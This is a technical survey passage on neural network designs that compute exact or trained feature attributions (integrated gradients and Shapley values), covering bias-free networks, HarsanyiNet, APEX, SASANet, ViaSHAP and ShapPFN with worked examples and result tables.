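Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly for a Shallow ShapNet because each of its modules takes only a few features as input. Other restrictions on a network also make exact attributions quick to compute. HarsanyiNet (2023) lets a hidden unit depend on any number of features but switches the unit off if any of them is absent. Two other designs, one that removes the network's biases and one that turns the network into a polynomial, give exact values of integrated gradients instead. This attribution is related to the Shapley value but treats features as changing gradually.

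### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input, one of the fastest attribution methods to compute, multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. In the running example, it gives (5, 3, 0), the attributions that failed the sum check earlier. They add up to 8 instead of 5 because the ReLU's bias of −1, multiplied by the unit's weight of 3, lowers the output by 3, and the method doesn't assign that −3 to any feature.

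Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the slope along the straight line from the reference values to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + t(x - r)\bigr)\,dt$$

On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the ReLU is off for the first half and on for the second. The slope for feature 1 rises from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5. The slope for feature 2 rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Feature 3 doesn't change, so it gets zero. The result is (3.5, 1.5, 0), the same as the Shapley values.

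Local accuracy holds because the output's rate of change along the line is its slope with respect to each feature times that feature's speed, summed over the features. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives $f(x) - f(r)$. Missingness holds because the factor $x_i - r_i$ is zero when a feature equals its reference value. The attributions depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it, unlike those of DeepLIFT and Deep ShapNets.

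Integrated gradients match the Shapley values in the running example only by coincidence. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input (1, 1), the unit is on only for the last third of the line, so integrated gradients give 2/3 and 1/3, as DeepLIFT did. The Shapley values are 1/2 each.

### From coalitions to small steps

In 1974 Shapley and the economist Robert Aumann published a version of the Shapley value for games with a continuum of players, each with a negligible effect alone. Economists use it to divide costs among customers who can demand any amount. Integrated gradients apply the same rule to a model, with feature values in place of demands.

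Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values to integrated gradients by cutting each feature into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a player. The steps arrive in random order, and each feature's credit is the sum of its steps' credits. If $m$ is large, about the same proportion of each feature's steps has arrived at any moment, so the input stays close to the straight line. For a smooth function, the Shapley values of the steps, summed for each feature, approach integrated gradients as $m$ grows. With $m = 1$, each feature arrives all at once, and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

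Shapley values use only inputs in which each feature has either its actual value or its reference value, whereas integrated gradients use only inputs on the straight line between the reference and the actual input. For an image with a black reference, the inputs on this line are dimmed copies of the image, which may be more realistic than a mixture of original and black pixels.

The difference also means that integrated gradients satisfy only weaker forms of the null player and symmetry axioms. They give zero to a feature if the function doesn't depend on it at all, but a feature can add nothing to any coalition even when the function does depend on it. For example, take the function $x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2^2$ at the input (1, 1), with reference values of zero. Its value is 0 for every coalition, so both features are null players and have Shapley values of zero, but integrated gradients give them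 1/3 and −1/3. Integrated gradients are guaranteed to treat two features alike if swapping them never changes the function and they have the same actual and reference values, but not if they only add the same amount as each other to every coalition that contains neither.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. For the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, because only the smaller number affects the result along the line. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the minimum stays at zero until both features are present. (For the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.)

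*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a more extreme example, the function $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input (2, 2). Shapley values divide the output equally between the two features, while integrated gradients give the first feature 100/101 of it. In general, integrated gradients divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but it can be defended in the same way as in Kumar and colleagues' product example, because removing either feature reduces the output to zero.

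The straight line isn't the only path that preserves symmetry, contrary to the 2017 paper on integrated gradients. Other such paths run straight when symmetric features have equal values but bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove replacement uniqueness results for integrated gradients, including a counterpart of Young's theorem. It requires local accuracy, linearity, zero attribution for features on which the function doesn't depend, and a condition that compares slopes. If one feature's slope in one model is never larger than another feature's slope in a second model, its attribution per unit of change must not be larger either. For smooth functions, only integrated gradients meets all four requirements. For ReLU networks, the result needs an extra condition, and the attribution must exist. It doesn't exist for the maximum of two numbers at the input (1, 1) with reference values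 of zero, because the two numbers are equal all along the line and the function has a kink there.

For most networks the integral has no simple formula, so people estimate it from gradients at 20 to 300 points. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

### Networks without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reduce this to one point by removing every bias from the network. A weighted sum without a bias doubles when its inputs double, and so does a ReLU. The same is true of the pooling steps in image networks that take an average or a maximum. The whole network therefore satisfies

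$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \ge 0$$

To see what this does to the slopes, differentiate both sides with respect to $x_i$. The left side gives $\alpha$ times the slope at $\alpha x$, and the right side gives $\alpha$ times the slope at $x$. The slope is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, apart from zero itself. Its average is its value at the end, and

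$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Gradient times input is now exact. Without its bias, the running example becomes $2x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + x_3$, which outputs 8 at the input (1, 1, 0). The attributions are still (5, 3, 0), but they now sum to the output. Removing the bias changed the network, which no longer has an interaction between features 1 and 2 at this input.

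A constant feature equal to 1 could replace the bias, but it would also receive credit. Writing the original unit as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_4)$ with $x_4 = 1$ restores the output of 5, and the attributions become (5, 3, 0, −3). The missing −3 is now assigned to a feature that means nothing to the user.

Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image networks, with and without biases, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is how often the right category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. The gap is the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients.

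| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Gap with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The networks lost between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The gap almost disappeared, and the remainder comes from the numerical estimate. The ResNet-50 had no normalisation layers.

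The saving matters most when training penalizes the attributions, because each training step then has to compute them. Hesse and colleagues tested this on a health survey, predicting ten-year survival from 118 features with only 100 training records. A sampled version of integrated gradients needed about 32 gradients per record to match the accuracy the bias-free network reached with one, and it did slightly better with more. When they timed both methods on a ResNet-50, a training step took 1.12 seconds with 32 gradients and 0.0086 seconds with one.

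Removing biases restricts what the network can compute. With a single feature, the output of a bias-free ReLU network is just two straight lines that meet at zero, so it can't represent a risk that rises up to a certain age and then falls. With many features, doubling the input doubles every logit, so the predicted class stays the same. This can be an advantage for photographs. When Hesse and colleagues lowered the contrast of the test images, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free version's stayed the same. But it would be a drawback in any task where the right class depends on the overall size of the measurements.

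The reference has to be zero, where the network always outputs zero. One could use another reference by subtracting it from every input before training, but could not change it afterwards. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a zero reference can mislead, since features near zero tend to get little credit.

The exact values that gradient times input gives for networks without biases are not always Shapley values. For example, such a network can compute $\min(2x_1, x_2) - \min(x_1, 2x_2)$. At the input (1, 1), with absent features set to 0, this function is 0 for every coalition, so both features are null players and their Shapley values are 0. Gradient times input gives them −1 and 1.

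### HarsanyiNet

HarsanyiNet, by Chen and colleagues, computes Shapley values over coalitions of features. Each hidden unit represents a single interaction, so the network can compute the Shapley values by splitting each interaction equally among the features involved.

Suppose a hidden unit $u$ depends only on a set of features $R_u$. It outputs $z_u$ when all of them are present and 0 when any of them is absent. This is $z_u$ times a unanimity game, so the unit's only interaction is $z_u$, and each feature in $R_u$ gets $z_u/|R_u|$. If the network's output is a weighted sum of all such units, with weights $w_u$, linearity gives

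$$\phi_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in R_u} \frac{w_u z_u}{|R_u|}$$

One run of the network produces every $z_u$, and the remaining arithmetic takes almost no time. For example, suppose one unit reads feature 1 and outputs 2, and another reads features 1 and 2 and outputs 3. With weights of 1, the network outputs 5, and the attributions are 3.5 and 1.5, as in the running example.

Ordinary units don't switch off like this, so HarsanyiNet adds an AND layer between the weighted sum and the ReLU. Each unit has a set of children $C_u$, which are features in the first layer and units of the previous layer after that:

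$$z_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{c \in C_u} a_c z_c \;\times \prod_{c \in C_u} \mathbf{1}[z_c \neq 0]\Bigr)$$

The product is 1 if every child is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The set $R_u$ is the union of the children's sets. An absent feature enters the network as 0, so if any feature in $R_u$ is absent, some first-layer unit beneath $u$ is zero, and the zero passes upwards to $u$. If all the features in $R_u$ are present, the children have their full values and so does $u$. Every unit therefore has either its full value or zero, as the formula for the Shapley values requires. The output has to be a weighted sum of units from all layers, because a further nonlinear step would create new interactions.

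The network learns which children each unit has. Every possible connection has a trainable number, and the connection exists if that number is positive. This on-or-off rule has no useful gradient, so training uses the rule to compute the output but adjusts the number with the gradient of a smooth function. Each unit started with about ten randomly chosen children in the networks for tables, and with about half of the available children in the image networks.

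### HarsanyiNet and ShapNets compared

Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with both kinds of ShapNet on two image datasets and three tabular datasets. They measured attribution error as the root mean square difference from exact Shapley values. For HarsanyiNet and Shallow ShapNets, the error was below 0.000001 in every case, which is rounding error.

| Data | HarsanyiNet accuracy | Shallow ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet attribution error |
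|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% | 0.409 |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% | 0.412 |
| Yeast | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% | 0.127 |
| TV news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% | 0.239 |

HarsanyiNet clearly improves on Shallow ShapNets, which are also exact but can't represent large interactions. Its advantage over Deep ShapNets is more in exactness than in accuracy. Deep ShapNets predicted slightly better on two of the three tabular datasets. On images, the reruns in the table were well below the accuracy that Wang and colleagues had reported. By the original figures, the Deep ShapNet is ahead on MNIST, and HarsanyiNet's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 16 points to 7.

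The image networks also differ in what they treat as a feature. A ShapNet gives each pixel an attribution. HarsanyiNet first passes the image through an ordinary convolution and a pooling step, then treats each position in the resulting grid as a feature. On CIFAR-10 the grid is 16 by 16. HarsanyiNet's values are exact for the grid positions but not for the pixels, because each position summarises a patch of pixels that overlaps its neighbours' patches, and setting a position to zero isn't the same as removing any particular pixels.

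This matters more in two harder tests, where HarsanyiNet took its input from a late layer of a pretrained VGG-16 network. Its accuracy was 95.5% on photographs of flowers, compared with 97.9% for a ResNet-50, and 96.75% on chest X-rays, compared with 96.3% for a specialised network. Each grid position in that layer already depends on a large part of the image, so an ordinary network had done much of the processing before the attribution began.

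Computing exact Shapley values for a whole image would have taken too long, so Chen and colleagues checked only 12 grid positions at a time. They also compared HarsanyiNet's attributions for whole images with sampled estimates. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 10,000 reduced the difference from 0.017 to 0.012 on MNIST and from 0.007 to 0.004 on CIFAR-10, roughly as expected if the remaining difference came from sampling. These checks mainly test the code, since the attributions are already proved to be exact Shapley values.

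### What the masking rule imposes

If a unit must drop to zero whenever one of its features is absent, the network has to treat a feature's reference value differently from even the closest other values. In the two-unit network above, suppose the second unit's weighted sum is $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the AND layer switches that unit off and the network outputs 2. If $x_2$ rises to any positive value, however small, the unit switches on and the output jumps to at least 3.5.

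Chen and colleagues smooth this jump to make training easier. They replace the product by

$$\Bigl(\prod_{c \in C_u}\tanh(\gamma z_c)\Bigr)^{1/|C_u|}$$

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The factor is still exactly 0 when a child is 0, so the attributions stay exact. For tables, though, they set $\gamma$ to 100, which makes the rise very steep. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 in the example still raises the output from 2 to about 3.3, while the original running example rises by only 0.03. This does little harm if 0 means that a word or symptom is absent. If 0 is an ordinary value such as the average age, the network may treat two people of nearly the same age very differently. The image networks in the comparison used a $\gamma$ of 1, which gives a much gentler curve.

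The rule also limits the number of interactions a network can represent, because each unit supplies at most one. The networks for tabular data had 300 units, while the 12 features of the census data have 4,095 possible interactions. Chen and colleagues say that HarsanyiNet doesn't restrict which interactions a network can represent, which is true in the sense that a unit may read any set of features. They also argue that ordinary networks use only a few strong interactions, and they found this in several networks trained on the same kinds of data. Their evidence for images is weaker, because they examined only eight regions of each digit.

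Deeper units read more features, because their sets are unions of their children's sets. A unit that reads every feature gives them all the same share. If most of the output came from such units, the attributions would be exact but nearly equal, so they would be little help in identifying which features mattered.

Training took 1.9 to 2.6 times as long per pass through the data as training a comparable ordinary network.

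### APEX

*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to integrated gradients. Its system, APEX, works on graph neural networks, which take nodes and links as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. For each node, a layer adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own and then transforms the sum.

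APEX makes the whole network a polynomial in the node features. It starts from a standard design, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), and replaces the ReLU with

$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2$$

where $\theta$ is learned. It also replaces the usual normalisation, which divides by a statistic of the data, with multiplication by learned constants. Adding neighbours and taking weighted sums don't raise the degree of a polynomial, and each squaring at most doubles it. After $L$ blocks the output has degree at most $2^L$, so its slopes have degree at most $2^L - 1$. A straight line doesn't raise the degree either, so the slope along the line is a polynomial in $t$ with the same limit.

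Numerical integration is exact for such a function if it uses enough well-chosen points. An integration rule with $m$ points has $2m$ free numbers, the position and weight of each point. In the nineteenth century, Carl Friedrich Gauss found how to choose them so that the rule is exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$. APEX therefore needs $m = 2^{L-1}$ points, which is eight for a network with four blocks.

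Two blocks can compute $(x_1^2 + x_2)^2$. At the input (1, 1), with reference values of zero, the slopes along the line are $4t^3 + 4t^2$ for feature 1 and $2t^2 + 2t$ for feature 2. The two-point rule averages the values at $t = 0.211$ and $t = 0.789$, which gives exactly 7/3 and 5/3, and these add up to the output of 4. The Shapley values are 2 and 2 because they split the term $2x_1^2x_2$ equally instead of two to one in favor of feature 1.

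Feng and colleagues compared their polynomial network, PolyGIN, with an ordinary GIN of almost the same size, averaging over ten runs:

| Data | GIN accuracy | PolyGIN accuracy | Training passes, GIN | Training passes, PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs | 97.29% | 96.43% | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Blood-brain barrier | 89.90% | 89.85% | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62% | 84.34% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
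| Film reviews | 90.95% | 90.23% | 20 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78% | 80.98% | 100 | 800 |

The polynomial network was less than one point behind on four datasets and ahead on the fifth, but on three of them it trained for two to eight times as many passes.

With eight points, the error in the sum of the attributions fell to machine precision, as the theory predicts. The more common rectangle, trapezoid and Simpson rules left visible errors with few points.

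Feng and colleagues also report that APEX found the nodes that matter to a prediction better than five other methods did. Removing its highest-ranked nodes lowered the probability of the predicted class more, and keeping only those nodes preserved it better. But ordinary numerical integrated gradients got almost identical scores on the same polynomial network, as one would expect, since both methods compute the same numbers. The exact rule saves evaluations and removes the need to choose the number of points, but it doesn't noticeably improve the ranking of the nodes.

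The saving disappears in deep networks, because every added block doubles the number of points. Ten blocks would need 512 points, whereas integrated gradients usually uses at most 300. Repeated squaring can also make the numbers inside the network very large, and Feng and colleagues say that their learned scaling doesn't guarantee stability at arbitrary depth. The method explains logits but not probabilities, which aren't polynomials. It also assigns attributions only to node features, so a chemical bond gets no attribution of its own.

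### Choosing between the designs

All three designs satisfy local accuracy, missingness and linearity. They differ in other ways:

| | Bias-free networks | HarsanyiNet | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is exact | Integrated gradients | Shapley values over coalitions | Integrated gradients |
| Null player and symmetry axioms | Only in the weaker form for whole functions | In full | Only in the weaker form for whole functions |
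| Reference values | Zero | Fixed before training, zero in the tests | Any, even after training |
| Interactions | Any size, but the output must scale with the input | Any size, at most one per unit | At most $2^L$ features |
| Work per explanation | One gradient | One run of the network | $2^{L-1}$ gradients |
| Measured cost | 0.2 to 1.4 points of top-5 accuracy | 1.9 to 2.6 times the training time per pass | Up to 0.9 points of accuracy and up to 8 times the training passes |

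The designs' drawbacks were measured on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The kind of feature is a better basis for choosing between them. A word or a symptom is either present or absent, and a value in between means little, so HarsanyiNet's values, which are based on coalitions of features, are a natural fit. HarsanyiNet's special treatment of zero also does the least harm with such features. A path from the reference to the input makes more sense for features that can take any value in between, such as the brightness of a pixel or the dose of a drug.

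For a loan decision, the reference may matter more than either consideration. An applicant might want to be compared with the average borrower, or with someone who was just approved. One trained APEX network could give exact attributions for both comparisons, if a polynomial network for tabular data predicted as well as the graph networks did. The other two designs would need a new network for each reference, or a post hoc attribution.

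## 2023 to 2026: networks trained to predict by summing Shapley values

HarsanyiNet and the other exact designs restrict what a network can compute. A looser approach lets an ordinary network output one number per feature and uses their sum as the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

Each number may depend on the whole input. In *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, Sun, Zhu and Xiong point out that several older designs have this form and differ only in the conditions they place on the numbers. In a neural additive model, for example, each number depends on only one feature.

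Without such a condition, the form doesn't restrict the function at all, because one can write any function this way by giving each feature an equal share of the output. The form guarantees that the attributions sum to the output, but the other properties have to come from training.

### SASANet

Sun, Zhu and Xiong's own design, SASANet (Shapley Additive Self-Attributing Neural Network), accepts any subset of the features as input, so it needs no reference values. The value of a coalition is the network's output when it receives only the features in that coalition.

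One part of the network takes the features in some order and outputs a marginal contribution $\Delta$ for each, given the features before it. Training adjusts these contributions so that the running total, starting from a constant $\phi_0$, predicts the label from the features received so far. A separate part, the attribution head, receives the features without an order. For each feature, training minimises the average over random orders of

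$$\bigl(\phi_i(x) - \Delta(x_i,\ \text{features before } i)\bigr)^2$$

The mean of a set of values is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them, so the head learns each feature's average marginal contribution. The final prediction is $\phi_0$ plus the sum of these averages. Sun and colleagues call this step distillation.

The averages are the Shapley values of the final prediction if the running total for any set of features is the same in every order. Otherwise they can be wrong. In the running example without feature 3, suppose feature 1 contributes 2 and then feature 2 contributes 3, but in the other order feature 2 contributes 0 and then feature 1 contributes 4. The head learns the averages, (3, 1.5), so the network outputs 4.5. It outputs 2 for feature 1 alone and 0 for feature 2 alone, so the exact Shapley values of its output are (3.25, 1.25).

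Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem deals with this by having the network train on every subset of features in every order. The running total then converges to the logit of the expected label given the features in the subset, which doesn't depend on their order. The theorem assumes that the network is flexible enough to reach the optimum, its gradients don't vanish, and training samples enough orders. In practice, each training step uses one random order per record.

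If only one training record has a particular value of a continuous measurement, the expected label given that value is the record's own label, 0 or 1, and its logit is infinite. Useful attributions therefore depend on the network generalising across similar records, which the theorem doesn't cover.

SASANet's value function is conditional because the target is an expected label. A feature can therefore receive credit for information it shares with another feature, as in the copied-feature example.

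The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on three classification tasks. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Income | Higgs boson | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.957 | 0.846 | 0.974 |
| Ordinary network | 0.952 | 0.877 | 0.962 |
| Neural additive model | 0.951 | 0.775 | 0.959 |
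| SASANet | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.967 |

The Higgs data are the most informative, because the additive model's low score suggests that interactions matter there. SASANet came within half a point of the ordinary network.

To check the attributions, Sun and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of SASANet's output from 10,000 orders for each of 1,000 test records per dataset. SASANet's attributions had a root mean square error of 0.001 to 0.113, including in tests where the researchers shifted all the inputs by large random amounts. Kernel SHAP's error ranged from 0.348 to 0.514.

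That comparison is less fair to Kernel SHAP than it looks. Kernel SHAP normally replaces absent features with values from other records, while SASANet leaves them out, so their attributions come from different games. For one Higgs record, Kernel SHAP gave two related features −6.26 and 6.14, while SASANet's largest attribution was 0.7. Sun and colleagues blame Kernel SHAP for ignoring the dependence between features, but its values may also correctly describe how the network responds to unrealistic mixtures of records.

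### ViaSHAP's training loop

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, do without the ordered module. Their method, ViaSHAP, uses the training loss of FastSHAP but applies it to the network's own output instead of a finished model's. Write $x^S$ for the input with every feature outside $S$ at its reference value, and $r$ for the input with all features at their reference values. The total loss for a record is

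$$\text{prediction loss} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(f(x^S) - f(r) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $f(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x)$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the Shapley loss. Coalitions come up with the same probabilities as in Kernel SHAP. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on the full record. The attributions it outputs add up to the prediction, which gives the prediction loss.
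2. Draw a random coalition $S$, set the other features to their reference values and run the network again.
3. Run it once more with every feature at its reference value, and subtract this output from the previous one.
4. Compare the difference with the sum of the attributions from step 1 for the features in $S$.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the prediction loss and the squared discrepancy together.

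A trained ViaSHAP network needs only the first run. On the Adult income data, it explained 1,000 predictions in 0.0026 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took 57 seconds. The extra runs make training slower. With 32 coalitions per record, a training pass over 1,000 records from the same data took about four times as long as a pass without coalitions.

### What holds always and what holds at the minimum

The attributions of a ViaSHAP network add up to its prediction even before training. Shapley values add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, so local accuracy with the correct constant also requires $f(r) = 0$. Minimising the loss pushes $f(r)$ towards zero. Alkhatib and colleagues also tried a version with a trainable constant, which suits tasks where the prediction at the reference should not be zero. The two versions had similar accuracy.

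The null player axiom and consistency have no such guarantee. Alkhatib and colleagues prove them, and conclude that the attributions are exact Shapley values, only for a network at the global minimum of the Shapley loss. The proofs assume that the discrepancy is zero for every coalition, which means that

$$f(x^S) = f(r) + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x) \quad \text{for every } S$$

This is an additive game, with no interactions. Taking $S = \{i\}$ gives $\phi_i(x) = f(x^{\{i\}}) - f(r)$, which depends only on feature $i$. The proofs therefore apply only when the network has become a generalized additive model on its training data, and such a model's Shapley values are easy to compute anyway.

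A different argument extends the result to networks with interactions. Suppose that $f(r) = 0$ and that the network is flexible enough to change its attributions without changing their sum. For a fixed function $f$, the Shapley loss is lowest when the attributions are the Shapley values of $f$, by Lundberg and Lee's regression result. If a network output any other attributions, replacing them with the Shapley values would lower the total loss without changing any prediction. So a network at the minimum of the total loss must output exact Shapley values, even though some Shapley loss remains.

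In practice, training does not reach the minimum loss. Alkhatib and colleagues show that if the discrepancy is at most $\varepsilon$ for every coalition, a null player's attribution is at most $2\varepsilon$ in absolute value. They treat a low average loss as enough to ensure that every discrepancy is small, but the average can be low even when a few coalitions have large discrepancies.

### A penalty on interactions

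The loss that remains at the minimum comes from interactions. In the running example without feature 3, the Shapley values are (3.5, 1.5). Feature 1 alone produces 2, which is 1.5 less than its attribution, and feature 2 alone produces 0, also 1.5 less. The average squared discrepancy is 2.25. For any two features with an interaction of $I$, it is $I^2/4$.

Training can reduce this term by weakening the interaction itself. Suppose the data contain (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often, with correct outputs of 0, 2, 0 and 5. With squared error as the prediction loss, $\beta$ set to 10, and the output at (0, 0) fixed at zero, the total loss is lowest when the other outputs are 2.88, 0.88 and 4.12. The attributions are then exact, but the interaction has shrunk from its correct value of 3 to 0.35.

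The penalty does not reduce accuracy if the inputs with absent features never occur in the data. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are missing from the example, the network can output 3.5 and 1.5 for them and still output 5 for (1, 1), so every prediction on real records stays correct and the Shapley loss is zero.

Sun and colleagues had warned that adding a Shapley penalty to the prediction loss could give a network conflicting objectives, so they chose distillation. Distillation avoids penalising interactions as long as it adjusts only the attribution head and leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.

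Alkhatib and colleagues also trained the same network without the Shapley loss, though they didn't measure the interactions in their networks. The AUCs of the two versions were within 0.01 of each other on 20 of 25 datasets. The version with the Shapley loss was significantly better overall, with its largest gain on a dataset where the other version did worse than chance. So the Shapley loss did little visible harm to predictions at the weight they used. Accurate prediction on these datasets may require few strong interactions, or the networks may have lost interactions mainly on inputs that don't occur.

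### ViaSHAP's predictions

The best version of ViaSHAP used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Alkhatib and colleagues compared it with two tree ensembles, XGBoost and random forests, and with TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that shows which features it selects. They also built ViaSHAP from multilayer perceptrons, ordinary networks that use weighted sums and ReLUs. The table gives the AUC on five of the 25 datasets.

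| Dataset | ViaSHAP, KAN | ViaSHAP, perceptron of equal size | TabNet | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| Electricity | 0.930 | 0.870 | 0.880 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| Jannis | 0.864 | 0.569 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.871 |
| PC2 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Theorem proving | 0.822 | 0.640 | 0.727 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

The KAN version had the best average rank across the 25 datasets. Its lead was statistically significant over TabNet and the perceptrons, but not over XGBoost and random forests. All the methods ran with default settings, so the result doesn't show how ViaSHAP compares with a tuned tree ensemble. On the electricity data, where the trees were far ahead, a KAN trained without the Shapley loss did no better than ViaSHAP, so the loss doesn't explain that gap.

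The perceptron versions ranked below every competitor, even with as many parameters as the KAN. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest using deeper networks. They didn't train the same perceptrons without the Shapley loss, so either the loss or the networks could have caused the low ranking.

### ViaSHAP's attributions

Alkhatib and colleagues computed reference Shapley values by running an unbiased form of Kernel SHAP until it converged. They first compared the network's attributions with these values using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers match in direction, ignoring their overall size. For the default KAN, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 on 20 of the 25 datasets but was 0.47 on the worst.

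The default version applies a link function, such as the sigmoid, to the sum of the attributions, so the attributions can be on a different scale from the reference values. Removing the link function made the attributions much more accurate. On the dataset with the worst score, the similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.95. Without a link function, one can also compare the sizes of the attributions using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and can be negative for poor agreement. The median $R^2$ across the datasets was about 0.93.

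Alkhatib and colleagues say that removing the link function didn't significantly affect prediction, but they also report that their statistical test rejected the hypothesis of no difference. Without it, the AUC fell on 14 datasets and rose on nine, and some of the falls were large, such as from 0.827 to 0.659 on PC2. The comparison with XGBoost used the version with a link function, so ViaSHAP's best predictions and its most accurate attributions come from different networks.

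ViaSHAP's own attributions had a higher $R^2$ on 21 of the 25 datasets than those of FastSHAP explainers trained for the networks without link functions. This is probably because ViaSHAP can adapt both the function and the attributions, while FastSHAP has to explain the function it is given.

Raising $\beta$ made the attributions more accurate with little effect on AUC, until the networks stopped learning properly at values above about 200. The gain in accuracy could mean that the networks estimated their Shapley values better, or that they had fewer interactions left to explain. The number of coalitions per record mattered much less, and even one coalition was enough for effective training.

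Replacing fixed reference values with marginal averages lowered the AUC on 13 of the 14 datasets tested and gave a negative $R^2$ on 11. On the abalone data, the attributions ranked the features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but $R^2$ was −14. Adding the same constant to every attribution could produce this pattern. With marginal averages, Shapley values add up to the output minus the average output, while ViaSHAP's attributions add up to the whole output. If ViaSHAP spread the average output equally over the features, every attribution would be off by the same amount, but their order would not change.

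Alkhatib and colleagues trained three ViaSHAP image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. They reported AUCs between 0.960 and 0.983, but no results for the same networks without the Shapley design. They also removed the half of each image with the highest attributions. For the version based on ResNet-50, the score fell to 0.554 with ViaSHAP's attributions and to 0.778 with FastSHAP's. The other two networks gave similar results. ViaSHAP's attributions were therefore better than FastSHAP's at finding the parts of an image that the networks rely on, but the test doesn't measure how close they are to exact Shapley values.

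### ShapPFN

A ViaSHAP network works only for the table it was trained on. Sena and Azevedo apply the same idea to a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that needs no further training for a new table. Their model, ShapPFN, explains its own predictions. Olsen and Christensen used such a network, TabPFN, to explain other models, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model being explained.

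ShapPFN builds on nanoTabPFN, a small version of TabPFN. It replaces the usual output step with two parts. One produces a base value shared by all the records to be predicted, and the other produces a number for each feature. The prediction for a class is the base value plus these numbers. Its Shapley loss resembles ViaSHAP's but uses marginal averages, filling in the absent features from randomly chosen records.

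The base supplies the constant that marginal averages need. Sharing it across all records matters because the Shapley loss leaves out the empty coalition. With a separate base for each record, the network could reach zero loss with the wrong attributions. In the running example without feature 3 and with fixed references, a base of −3 and attributions of (5, 3) give the correct values of 2 for {1}, 0 for {2} and 5 for {1, 2}. The only wrong value is for the empty coalition, which gets −3 instead of 0.

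Sena and Azevedo also trained ShapPFN without the Shapley loss to isolate its effect. Both versions have the same additive structure, so their feature attributions add up exactly to the prediction.

| | nanoTabPFN | ShapPFN, structure only | ShapPFN with Shapley loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC, 45 datasets | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 |
| $R^2$ with Kernel SHAP, 14 datasets | – | 0.179 | 0.963 |
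| Cosine similarity | – | 0.750 | 0.987 |
| Rank correlation | – | 0.687 | 0.954 |

With the Shapley loss, ShapPFN predicted as well as nanoTabPFN and nearly as well as a random forest, which averaged 0.851. The full TabPFN averaged 0.872. In tic-tac-toe, ShapPFN did better than nanoTabPFN, with an AUC of 0.722 against 0.689, even though a win depends on three squares together and a penalty on interactions might be expected to hurt. A random forest reached 0.899.

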